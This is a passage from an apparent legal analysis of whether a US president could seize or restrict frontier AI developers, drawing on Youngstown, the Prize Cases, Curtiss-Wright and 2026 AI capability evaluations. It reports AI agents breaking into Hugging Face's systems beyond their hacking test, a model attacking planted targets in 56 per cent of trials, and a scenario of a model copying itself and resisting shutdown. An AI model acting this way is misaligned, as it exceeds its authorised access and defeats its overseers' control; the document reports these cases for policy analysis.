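Control short of seizure can be legally doubtful too. Shareholders of the chipmaker Intel sued the company's board and the government, claiming that officials had no right to demand shares in return for grants Intel had received under an earlier programme. Taylor-Kale (2026), in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, welcomed the suit as a check that Congress had failed to provide. Somin suggests that a government might avoid having to compensate owners by pressing them to give up control instead of confiscating their shares.

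That possibility should trouble opponents of seizure who fear concentrated power. A president who obtains surveillance tools through contracts and threats has the same tools as one who seizes the developer, and a court may have no single order to strike down. The argument that seizure is unnecessary is therefore hard to reconcile with the argument that a president should not hold this technology at all.

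### Disputes that remain

On the law, the two sides still disagree about:

- whether Black's rule binds a future court, or only the narrower ground that Congress had prescribed other procedures;
- whether Congress has prescribed anything comparable for AI;
- whether a president's promise to obey Congress counts for much when he can veto its decision;
- whether a judge may weigh what a president could later do with the system;
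- whether courts may examine a president's finding that an emergency exists. Vinson assumed that they could, without deciding the point, and it would matter more in a case about AI if much of the evidence were classified.

On the facts, they disagree about:

- whether any particular model is as dangerous as the government claims;
- whether Congress could act before the harm occurred;
- whether inspection, contracts or a licence would be enough;
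- how much a president would gain from a seized developer that he could not buy or download.

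## Whether frontier AI is a weapon under the president's command

A government lawyer defending a seizure could argue that a frontier model is a weapon, and that the president controls weapons as commander in chief of the army and navy. Ackerman's "weapon of mass destruction" is one version of this claim, and a defence of the June 2026 export directive on AI models used the phrase "cyber weapon". The claim may mean any of three things, which would help a president to different degrees.

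People who call a frontier model a weapon may mean that someone can aim it at a target and do damage with it. A president who could prove this would argue that he was disarming a private party or answering an attack, which is closer to a commander's work than keeping factories open. They may instead mean that the model is an input to weapons, because engineers can use it to design missiles or write software for drones. Truman made that argument about steel and lost. Or they may mean that the model is a defence contractor's product on which the armed forces have come to rely. That would make the developer's contracts and the statutes on military supply relevant, but it doesn't depend on the model being dangerous, since a company that sells boots to the army is also a defence contractor.

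### What the models have done in tests

The best evidence that a model is itself a weapon comes from hacking tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling the whole network, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. Over ten attempts it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

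AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive research. It has separate zones for corporate, management and research systems, and its machines have automated protection. AISI did not deliberately build a route through it. The models started with a network connection but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research zone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models gained that control in every run they completed. The table combines these results with those in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and the run counts in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

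| Network | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps, undefended) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened, no planted route) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated fault) |
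| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

Both networks were easier targets than a well-run company's. The Last Ones had no defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Nobody was monitoring Zero Energy either, the models ran without their safeguards, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature because it clashed with the simulation. Help Net Security adds that a set-up mistake let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre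 (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

OpenAI had already reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability under its own safety rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached that level. A model can qualify in either of two ways:

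- It finds previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and builds working attacks on them, without human help.
- It devises and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a hardened web browser and operating system. The model built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

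A government lawyer would quote all this, and a developer could hardly call its own finding alarmist. But "Critical" is a label the company uses to decide which safeguards a model needs, and it has no legal effect. Two days later OpenAI released Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round Astra's limits on hacking, the model had refused 91.5 per cent of requests. A judge might hesitate to treat Astra as a weapon when its maker sells it for office work and defenders can use it to find security flaws before attackers do.

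There is less evidence from real software and real attacks than from simulations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra succeeded in 63 per cent of the easy tasks, against 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. "AI-assisted" can cover anything from a better-written email to an automated break-in, so the figure is weak evidence of what the strongest models contributed.

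Anthropic published a system card, or safety document, with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The company judged that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel ones. This makes the model look more like an input than a weapon, since someone would still have to produce the agent and release it.

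A president would have trouble using any of these results to show that an emergency exists. They measure what a model can do when a tester directs it, often with its safeguards off. They don't show whether anyone is about to use it against the United States, or whether taking over the developer would prevent that. The results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could reliably finish had been doubling every 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that trend.

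### Harm that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that work through a task on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking a hacking test, and OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone outside it. OpenAI now plans for both people misusing a model and a model taking unauthorised actions itself. It based a later test on the incident, placing tempting targets around a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 per cent of trials, while Astra never did.

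The incident makes it harder to argue that frontier AI is a weapon. Soldiers aim a weapon, but a system that attacks a target its owner never chose is more like a chemical leak, which governments ordinarily handle through statutes, regulators and the courts. But the incident also helps a president's case, because it shows that a developer's good intentions don't ensure that its product is safe. That is a reason to inspect or halt the system, but not to think the army would control it better.

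### Who supplies the armed forces

Even if a court accepted that a model is a weapon, the president would still have to show that a commander in chief may take a weapon that belongs to someone else. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and maintain a navy. As Jackson wrote in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, "only Congress can provide him an army or navy to command". The president therefore cannot add to the forces he commands by declaring that private property is military. Jackson also pointed to the Third Amendment, under which the army may lodge soldiers in private houses in wartime only as the law prescribes.

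Justice Jackson discussed an earlier dispute over weapons in his footnotes to the Supreme Court's steel case. In 1940, Roosevelt wanted to send Britain some ageing destroyers and some small patrol boats that were still under construction. Jackson, then his Attorney General, advised that a statute let him dispose of the destroyers if the navy could spare them, but that Congress had prohibited the transfer of the boats. Roosevelt sent only the destroyers. He did not claim that being commander in chief let him ignore the statutes, even though these were warships for his own navy. A president who claimed that power over an AI model would be going further, because the model belongs to a private company.

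The government seized the gunmaker Smith & Wesson during the First World War. In 1944 Attorney General Francis Biddle told a House committee that none of the wartime statutes could have supported that seizure, and he offered the seizure as evidence of the president's inherent power. He was defending the more recent seizure of a retailer, Montgomery Ward, which his own formal opinion had justified by statute. In the 1952 steel case, Justice Frankfurter found from the Smith & Wesson records that the officers who took the company believed they were acting under a statute, so he refused to count the seizure as a precedent for Truman. It therefore does not support the claim that a president may seize weapon makers on his own authority.

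Jackson would have allowed a president "the widest latitude of interpretation" in commanding armed force against the outside world, but not in turning it inward because of a lawful dispute between employers and workers.

An AI case could fall between the two. If foreign hackers were using an American developer's model to attack power stations, an order to cut them off would be aimed at an enemy but take effect inside a private company. Burton's reservation about a threatened attack would help the president here, as would *Russell*, the case about the Civil War steamers. But the order would end when the attack did, and it would not entitle the president to keep the model for his own forces.

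### North American Aviation as a test

If a developer counts as a defence contractor, the nearest precedent is the North American Aviation seizure of 1941. Justia notes that Jackson justified that seizure at the time by an "aggregate" of presidential powers. Vinson emphasized this in his dissent, and Jackson replied that he would not let his "earlier partisan advocacy" bind him as a judge. Each distinction Jackson drew in his footnote on the seizure can be tested against the case of an AI developer.

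The first is the contract to supply the government. A developer that sells to the armed forces, as Anthropic did before its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, is closer to North American than the steel companies were. But a contract to use a model usually limits that use. A developer that insists on those limits is performing the contract, and the president would be a customer who wants different terms. Even a developer that broke the contract would have promised the government a service, and the remedy need not include its training code or its other customers' business.

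The related statute, section 9 of the Selective Service Act of 1940, covered plants that refused government orders. North American's workers were on strike, so the statute did not fit exactly, but Jackson thought the seizure "entirely consistent with congressional policy". This is the most useful part of the footnote for a president because it suggests that a statute on a closely related subject might be enough to support a seizure. A developer that refused a compulsory order would fit such a statute better than North American did, but the president could then act under the statute and would not need inherent power.

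An AI developer might come closest to North American in its owners' consent. North American's owners had admitted that the situation was beyond their control. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the government to have the power to halt a model that has become too powerful to contain easily. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that Sam Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman warned the same day that something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control".

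These statements fall short of consent in advance, though a government lawyer might present them that way. Amodei was proposing legislation, which implies that the government lacked the power he described. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model temporarily and did not propose that it take over the company, which had sold shares to the public two weeks earlier. Altman and Brockman were writing about future systems, whereas North American's owners had lost control of a plant that day. A developer that lost control of a model and asked for help would be much closer to the North American case.

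The strike at North American was also unlawful, since it broke the union's own agreement. National labour leaders approved of the seizure, and Jackson repeated a description of the strike as a Communist-led protest against American aid to the countries fighting Germany. He contrasted it with the "loyal, lawful" disagreement in steel. Researchers who resign rather than work for the Pentagon, or a company that turns down a contract, are acting as lawfully as the steelworkers were. Theft by an insider, or a model doing damage that its owner could not stop, would be closer to the 1941 strike.

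The last point of comparison is government property inside the plant. A developer might hold classified data or run a copy of its model on a government system, and officials could try to secure those. But the model's weights normally belong to the developer.

The footnote therefore helps a president only in the unusual case where a developer with defence contracts has lost control of its system and wants the government to step in. A developer that is working normally and objects is not much like North American, even if it has military customers.

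### The atomic comparison

Geoghegan, in The New Republic, compares his plan with "taking control of the Manhattan Project from private enterprise", which he thinks a president could have done on inherent power. But the project, which built the first atomic bombs, was never a private enterprise. Roosevelt approved it and paid for the early work partly from emergency funds Congress had given him. The army ran it from 1942. Most of its cost of about $2 billion came from military appropriations worded so vaguely that few members of Congress knew what they were paying for. War Department officials told a handful of congressional leaders about the project in 1944.

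The army could also use statutes such as the First War Powers Act of 1941, which relaxed the normal rules for war contracts. It bought land for its plants or condemned it through the courts, and companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide built and ran plants for the government under contract. Roosevelt therefore developed the most powerful weapon of the war, in near-total secrecy, without seizing an existing company on his own authority. A president who wanted a government-owned frontier model could do something similar if Congress supplied the money.

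Congress later put the whole field under government ownership by statute. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, almost a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. It made a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the owner of all the country's fissionable material, meaning the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. It also gave the commission the plants that produced that material, except for small research facilities, and provided compensation for people whose property it took. The act even set out the president's power to direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under licence.

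Supporters of a presidential power can fairly reply that Congress could take its time in 1946 because the government already held every bomb and every plant, whereas private companies hold the frontier models. That difference strengthens the case for a brief halt while Congress legislates. It does less to justify a permanent takeover, because Congress took only about a year to settle who would own the bomb and could do the same for AI. The comparison is also imperfect because businesses use frontier models every day, while the atomic bomb had no ordinary customers. A president who took over a model would be running a commercial service, much as Truman's Secretary of Commerce was running steel companies.

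### What would settle the question

Congress could settle much of this question by defining models above some level of ability as weapons and saying who may own them. That law would then determine whether the president could take a model, and the president would have little use for inherent power. Without such a law, a court would have to decide whether a commander in chief may take control of private property inside the United States because someone is using it, or is about to use it, to attack the country. The steel case left that question open.

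The 2026 tests do not provide the evidence a president would need to win on that point. He would have to show that the model in question could defeat a network with people defending it, that the developer's safeguards had failed or were about to, and that taking control would stop the attack, which would be difficult if the attackers could switch to a rival model. Mathur reports that the next version of AISI's Zero Energy will have stronger isolation and separate starting points inside and outside the network, which should make it clearer how much the models gained from their head start in the first version. But stronger evidence that the model is useful as a weapon would not help a president who wants it for his own forces, because it would show more plainly that the model is among the things the Constitution leaves Congress to provide.

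## Whether a decisive and irreversible lead creates emergency power

A president who could not show that an AI model is a weapon might argue instead that whoever first builds a much better model will permanently dominate everyone else. The danger would then be coming second, and the president would seize a developer so that either the United States came first or nobody did.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether a single project might gain such an advantage, which he defined as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The definition is demanding. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because the holder might have to be safe from every existing and future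 attack.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, applied the idea to the rivalry between the United States and China in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, he expects AI that can do any remote job by about 2027. That AI would speed up AI research and, within roughly another year, produce systems far beyond human ability, which would then accelerate every kind of science, including military science. Lawfare quotes his conclusion that reaching this stage first would confer "a decisive economic and military advantage". Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called the essay useful but warned that it relied on a lot of speculation and projection.

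*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage that Aschenbrenner's phrase combines. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear even those, and its rivals would be at its mercy. Only a strategic monopoly comes close to what Bostrom defined.

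### How a lead is supposed to become permanent

Most technological leads shrink as rivals copy the leader. AI might be an exception because an AI could do AI research. A developer would train a model that does this research as well as its own staff, run thousands of copies, and have them design a better model, which would do the research faster still. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this an intelligence recursion. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works at 100 times human pace. They don't claim that progress would speed up anywhere near a millionfold, but even a tenfold gain would fit ten years of development into one.

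At that rate, a developer that started six months before its rival would be ahead by five years of progress at the old pace when the rival began. But the rival would then speed up too. If its research accelerated as much as the leader's had, it would stay six months behind, and it would catch up if progress levelled off. For the lead to become permanent, the leader would have to keep pulling away or use its advantage to stop the rival. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that a first mover's advantage might last for years or indefinitely.

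A president's lawyer who wanted to turn this theory into emergency power would need five premises:

1. The lead would be decisive.
2. Nobody could reverse it.
3. It is near.
4. Seizing the developer would secure the lead for the country, or prevent anyone from gaining it.
5. Congress cannot act in time.

### Whether the lead would be decisive and lasting

pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, observes that much thinking about AI policy assumes that a sufficiently large lead would allow world domination, and sets out to examine how. The ways that Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest include finding every hidden missile submarine and mobile launcher, or building a defence that could stop any missile fired in return. Each would need sensors or interceptors as well as clever designs, and somebody would have to build and test them. A cyberweapon would need no factory, but the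 authors class an attack on a rival's critical infrastructure as subnuclear.

The United States had a monopoly on a seemingly decisive weapon, the atomic bomb, from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but it did not dominate the world. Supporters of the theory can fairly answer that the United States had few bombs at first and chose not to use them on Moscow. That answer implies that a technical lead becomes decisive only if its holder is willing to use it, and a court would have to predict that willingness as well.

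The current evidence is mixed on whether a rival could catch up. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with 58 in late September 2026. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which anyone can download. Three weeks earlier the top score had been 53, shared by OpenAI and Anthropic. jhallard's estimate that a frozen frontier model might trail hobbyists' models within a year also suggests that rivals could catch up. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, despite American export controls, and argues that the idea of a single gated frontier is out of date.

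But downloads show which models people build on, and a popular model is not necessarily a leading one. More importantly, these figures cover developers whose research still depends heavily on people. If one of them automated its research and kept the results to itself, the gap could widen quickly, and public test scores would not reveal it. The evidence of a short lag therefore makes a permanent lead less likely but does not rule it out. A stolen copy could also erase a lead quickly, so a president who argues that weights are easy to steal undercuts the claim that a lead in them would be permanent.

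### How near it is

AI progress has been fast. METR, a research group, measures the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR later cut some recent figures by up to a fifth, and by May it could no longer measure the best models reliably because they were completing tasks at the upper limit of its tests. Progress has also been steady on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Epoch found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A president who sees a steady trend like this one can present the evidence to Congress.

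The developers' own findings on automated research are more helpful to the president's case. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge that share. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. People still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

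Outside researchers have found a larger gap between doing the engineering and doing good research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and the developers may have better systems in-house.

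Forecasts differ by decades. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a roughly 60 per cent chance of an AI building its own successor, with no human involvement, by the end of 2028. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 among experts who assume that such AI arrives this century. The institute used a stricter definition than Metaculus, and it thinks its experts have been underestimating progress. None of these forecasts was about a decisive lead, which would have to come later.

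A government could reasonably plan for 2028 on this evidence, but it could not swear that the harm would begin within days, as Truman's officials did about steel.

### Whether seizure would help

A president might want to win the race or to stop it, but seizure serves either aim poorly. If he stopped the leading American developer, its competitors, including those in China, would carry on, and the country might end up further behind. If he wanted to win, he would have to keep the researchers working and make faster progress than the company would have made on its own.

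A race run by the government could also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject proposals for a national project to build superintelligence in a guarded desert compound, because satellites could find it, missiles could reach it, and many of the best researchers for it are Chinese nationals. China would have good reason to sabotage such a project before it succeeded. They think the United States and China are already close to a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each holds back because the other could wreck its data centres or corrupt its training runs. If they are right, a seizure announced as a bid for dominance would make the country less safe.

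They also fear that officials in a race would accept a risk of losing control of the AI that they would otherwise never accept. They think a full-speed recursion with present safeguards would probably lead to that loss of control. The same danger gives a president a better reason to halt a recursion already under way at one company, at least long enough to find out what is happening. Protecting the weights from theft would preserve a lead more directly than replacing the management would. This premise therefore supports the limited claim, to inspect, secure or halt, much better than the full one.

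### What Burton and Clark left open

Even if a president could prove all this, he would still need a legal rule that allows him to seize property when the danger is grave. The best places to look for one are the separate opinions of Justices Burton and Clark, who both voted against Truman.

Burton's reservation about an imminent invasion or threatened attack is the narrower of the two. In the Supreme Court's steel case, he also distinguished the strike, for which Congress had prescribed procedures, from an emergency for which Congress "outlines no governmental policy". He added that no one was claiming Truman had given a military command to a nation waging total war or about to face one.

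The United States was at war in Korea when Burton wrote this. If that war was not the kind of emergency he had in mind, a peacetime technological race falls well short of it. A president would have to argue that a rival's decisive lead is itself a threatened attack. That argument might be persuasive if the rival were about to use its lead to attack, but the ability to attack is not enough, or presidents would have had emergency power throughout the Cold War.

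Clark went further and refused to join Black's opinion. According to Justia, he and the dissenters rejected its central proposition, that a president needs Congress's permission in advance for anything Congress could have ordered. Under Clark's rule, the gravity of the crisis determines the president's power only where Congress has laid down no procedure for him to follow.

Clark's rule suits the AI argument better than Burton's because it depends on how grave the danger is and does not require an attack. Few dangers would be graver than permanent domination by a foreign power. But Clark described the president's authority as one for "grave and imperative" emergencies. An imperative emergency requires immediate action, and a grave danger two years away may not.

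Clark was also sceptical about pleas of urgency. In a footnote, he pointed out that Truman could have placed compulsory orders for steel and seized any mill that failed to fill them. In September 1918 the government had served such an order on an enamelling company in Pennsylvania and seized its plant the same day. Truman's lawyers never explained why he could not have done the same. A president who relied on Clark would therefore have to show that no statute offered a procedure for the crisis, including one that worked within a day.

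In *Youngstown, Hamdan, and "Inherent" Emergency Presidential Policymaking Powers*, Young (2007) counts seven justices who left room for some emergency power, adding Frankfurter and Jackson to Burton, Clark and the three dissenters. Jackson's inclusion is uncertain. Young thinks Jackson's remark about how easily Congress can grant emergency powers may leave room for presidential power in a crisis when Congress cannot act, but he acknowledges that Jackson can also be read as rejecting such powers altogether.

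Young would recognise an emergency power that lasts only until Congress can respond. His example is a quarantine for bird flu, imposed when no statute covers it and the outbreak could become critical in hours. He finds some support in *Hamdan*, the 2006 case on military trials, where Justice Stephen Breyer stressed that no emergency had prevented the president from consulting Congress. Young would let courts decide when the emergency is over. He also suggests letting Congress end the power by a vote of both houses that the president could not veto, so that a president could not keep the power by vetoing attempts to end it. That would require the Supreme Court to narrow *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which generally requires such votes to go to the president for signature or veto.

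### Sudden attack and the *Prize Cases*

The strongest precedent for acting without Congress is the Supreme Court's 1863 decision in *Preciat et al v. United States (The Prize Cases)*. In April 1861, after Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter, President Lincoln proclaimed a blockade of southern ports. Congress did not meet until July. The navy was capturing ships by May, and on 10 July it took the *Amy Warwick*, which was carrying coffee from Rio under a captain who did not know there was a war. The owners argued that only Congress could create the state of war that made such captures lawful.

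The Court upheld the blockade by five votes to four. Justice Robert Grier wrote that a president facing an invasion is "bound to resist force by force" and need not wait for special authority from Congress. He said the same of a rebellion on this scale. He also let the president decide how much force the crisis demanded. The dissenters thought only Congress could turn a rebellion into a war with these legal consequences.

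A president's lawyer would stress the Court's deference to Lincoln, but three features of the case limit its value as precedent. First, statutes of 1795 and 1807 already let Lincoln use the armed forces against invasion and insurrection. Second, Congress approved his acts afterwards. Grier did not concede that this was necessary, but Clark classed the case as one of later ratification. Third, nobody could doubt that the war existed. Grier called it a fact the Court was bound to know, and Britain had already proclaimed its neutrality. A lead in AI research, by contrast, might exist only in a company's internal test results, which judges could not know about unless someone showed them.

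The ships also belonged to residents of enemy territory or, in the government's view, were running a blockade. Neither is true of a loyal American company that has built a good model.

### Hours or years

Suppose that late on a Saturday the intelligence agencies conclude that a foreign state will attack the country's air traffic control system before dawn. They do not know which software flaws the attack will use. An American developer has an unreleased model that could probably find the flaws in time, but the company refuses to run it. The president orders officials to take control of the model for the night.

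Suppose the agencies conclude that a Chinese company will automate AI research within two years and could then open a lead that nobody could close. The president takes over the American developer to get there first.

The two-year danger may be far greater, but the overnight case is much closer to what the justices left open. An attack is coming, Congress could not pass a law in time, and the order would end when the flaws were repaired. Burton's reservation fits this case almost exactly, and so does Clark's rule if no statute provides a procedure. The president might still lose, because Black's opinion made no emergency exception for private industry at home, and the *Prize Cases* concerned using force against an enemy, not compelling a bystander to help.

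In the two-year case, nobody has attacked, Congress would be in session for most of the period, and voters would elect a new House before it ended. The order would also have no natural end, since a president who must stay ahead of China would need the developer for as long as China kept trying to catch up. A power that lasts only until Congress can act would do little to support such an open-ended order.

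Jackson's footnotes in the steel case include an early example of the difference between repelling an attack and going further. In 1801 President Jefferson reported that an American ship had captured a Tripolitan cruiser that attacked it, then released the cruiser once it was disabled. He told Congress that without its approval he could not go "beyond the line of defense". Taking over a company to win a contest for supremacy goes well beyond that line, though stopping an imminent attack does not.

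### Years of warning

People have been warning about a decisive lead in AI since at least 2014, and in 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would be running some kind of AI project by 2027 or 2028. Opponents of a seizure can fairly ask why a president who had heard these warnings never asked Congress for a law. Truman faced the same objection over a shorter period. Clark noted that mediation had delayed the steel strike for 99 days, which was enough time to go to Congress.

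Congress can act quickly when it believes a danger is real. It passed the First War Powers Act eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Earlier in 1941, Roosevelt had asked for authority to take over foreign ships lying idle in American harbours, and Congress soon granted it. But Congress does not always give presidents the authority they request. In 1917, President Woodrow Wilson asked it to approve arming merchant ships, while telling it that he already had the power. A handful of senators filibustered the bill, and Wilson armed the ships anyway.

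The better answer for the president's side is that officials can be warned of a crisis without knowing when it will come. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes how a crisis could develop faster than Congress could act. In its scenario, one generation of models doubles or triples the speed of a company's research, and the next multiplies it by ten. Officials know runaway progress is possible but have given it a low priority, and Congress has passed no important legislation. The company, afraid of its competitors, lets the new model do much of the research, and the model soon becomes able to copy itself elsewhere and resist being shut down. Even after years of general warnings, a president could learn of this with only two days left to act.

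The scenario was chosen because it is plausible, with no estimate of how likely it is. The proposed remedy is to prepare, with inspectors inside the companies, a hotline for worried employees, agreed triggers for action and regular drills. These measures would give a president earlier warning of a jump. They would also give Congress an occasion to decide in advance what the president may do, and under Clark's rule the president would then have to follow whatever procedure Congress had set.

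If a president sees the danger coming but never asks Congress for authority, his claim that there was no time looks weak. If he asks and Congress votes it down, a court may treat the refusal as the justices in the steel case treated the 1947 vote against a seizure power in labour disputes. He is best placed if he has asked for a law and Congress has not yet voted when the crisis arrives.

### What a president would have to prove

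A case would come within the exception that Burton and Clark left open if the president could show that:

- a particular attack, or a particular system escaping its owner's control, was under way or expected within hours or days;
- Congress could not pass a law before the harm occurred, and he had reported to it at once;
- no statute laid down a procedure for that kind of crisis;
- he took only what he needed to stop the harm, and would give it back when the danger passed or Congress decided otherwise.

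A rival's lead could meet these conditions only in an extreme case. The president would need evidence that the rival was days away from being able to disarm the United States, that it meant to do so at once, and that taking control of an American developer would stop it. If the evidence showed only that the rival would probably be ahead in two years, the president would have a strong argument to put to Congress.

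## Whether foreign-affairs power can keep model weights from rival states

A president could try to protect a lead in AI without taking over a company, by forbidding the developer to let its model weights leave the country. The developer would keep its files, staff and American customers. The president would be on firmer legal ground than Truman was, mainly because Congress has passed laws on exports. Dealing with other countries is also more obviously a president's job than settling a pay dispute at home. But the Constitution gives Congress the power "to regulate Commerce with foreign Nations", so a president who blocked a transfer on inherent power alone would be acting in a field that belongs largely to Congress.

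### What *Curtiss-Wright* decided

Lawyers who claim a broad presidential power over foreign affairs usually start with *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), the arms-sales case that Jackson used as an example of a president acting with Congress's approval. In 1934, Congress passed a resolution that let Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay if he found that a ban might help end their war. He proclaimed the ban the same day. Prosecutors then charged Curtiss-Wright with conspiring to sell aircraft machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that the ban was void because Congress had delegated its lawmaking power to the president.

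The Supreme Court rejected that defence by seven votes to one. Justice George Sutherland wrote that Congress may give a president more discretion abroad than at home, because the president has diplomats and confidential information and needs secrecy. That was enough to decide the case, but Sutherland also called the president the "sole organ of the federal government in the field of international relations", with a power that does not require an act of Congress.

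Government lawyers have quoted that passage ever since. But Congress had authorized Roosevelt's action by statute, so the Court did not need to decide what he could have done without one, as Jackson pointed out in the steel case. Jackson regarded much of Sutherland's opinion as dictum, meaning remarks that were not needed to decide the case and do not bind later courts. He thought Sutherland had at most hinted that a president might act abroad without Congress's authority, not that he might violate a statute.

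The facts of *Curtiss-Wright* would help a president more than its language. Roosevelt barred an American company from selling arms to foreigners, which is close to banning the export of model weights. But he acted under a statute, and a president without one could rely only on the opinion's dictum about foreign-affairs power.

### Iranian claims, a passport and tariffs

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) offers such a president more support, because the Court upheld an order that no statute specifically authorised. President Jimmy Carter had won the release of the American hostages in Tehran partly by agreeing to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, a company that said an Iranian agency owed it more than $3 million, objected. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 covered the transfer of frozen Iranian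 assets, but no statute specifically authorised suspending the lawsuits. The Court allowed the suspension because presidents had been settling claims against foreign governments since 1799, Congress had passed laws that accommodated the practice, and Congress had not objected to this agreement.

A president's lawyer could not borrow that reasoning, because presidents have no similar history of blocking exports on their own authority. Congress has authorised export controls by statute since at least 1940. When the main export statute lapsed for most of the period from 1994 to 2018, presidents kept the regulations in force by invoking the 1977 emergency statute. This history of relying on statutes is poor evidence that presidents can block exports without one. The Court also said in *Dames & Moore* that it was not recognising a general power to settle claims, let alone a power over American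 companies' dealings with foreigners.

In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), a president won even though he had defied a statute. Congress had told the State Department to record "Israel" as the birthplace of any American born in Jerusalem who asked for it. The department refused, because successive presidents had declined to recognise any country's sovereignty over the city. The Court held that only the president may recognise foreign states and struck the provision down. But it would not endorse the wider power that government lawyers found in *Curtiss-Wright*. Justice Kennedy wrote that the executive "is not free from the ordinary controls and checks of Congress" merely because a case involves foreign affairs. Deciding who may buy an American company's software is trade policy and has little to do with recognising a government.

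The tariff ruling of February 2026, *Learning Resources*, concerned the same emergency statute as the Iranian case. The statute lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, but the Court held six to three that this does not include taxing them. The ruling did not affect the statute's power to block transactions outright, so a president could still try to use it against a sale of weights to a foreign buyer. Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues also required clear authority from Congress under the major questions doctrine, and refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three justices in the majority did not rely on that doctrine, but their votes still show that the Court will not always read an old statute broadly when a president invokes national security.

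### The directive of June 2026

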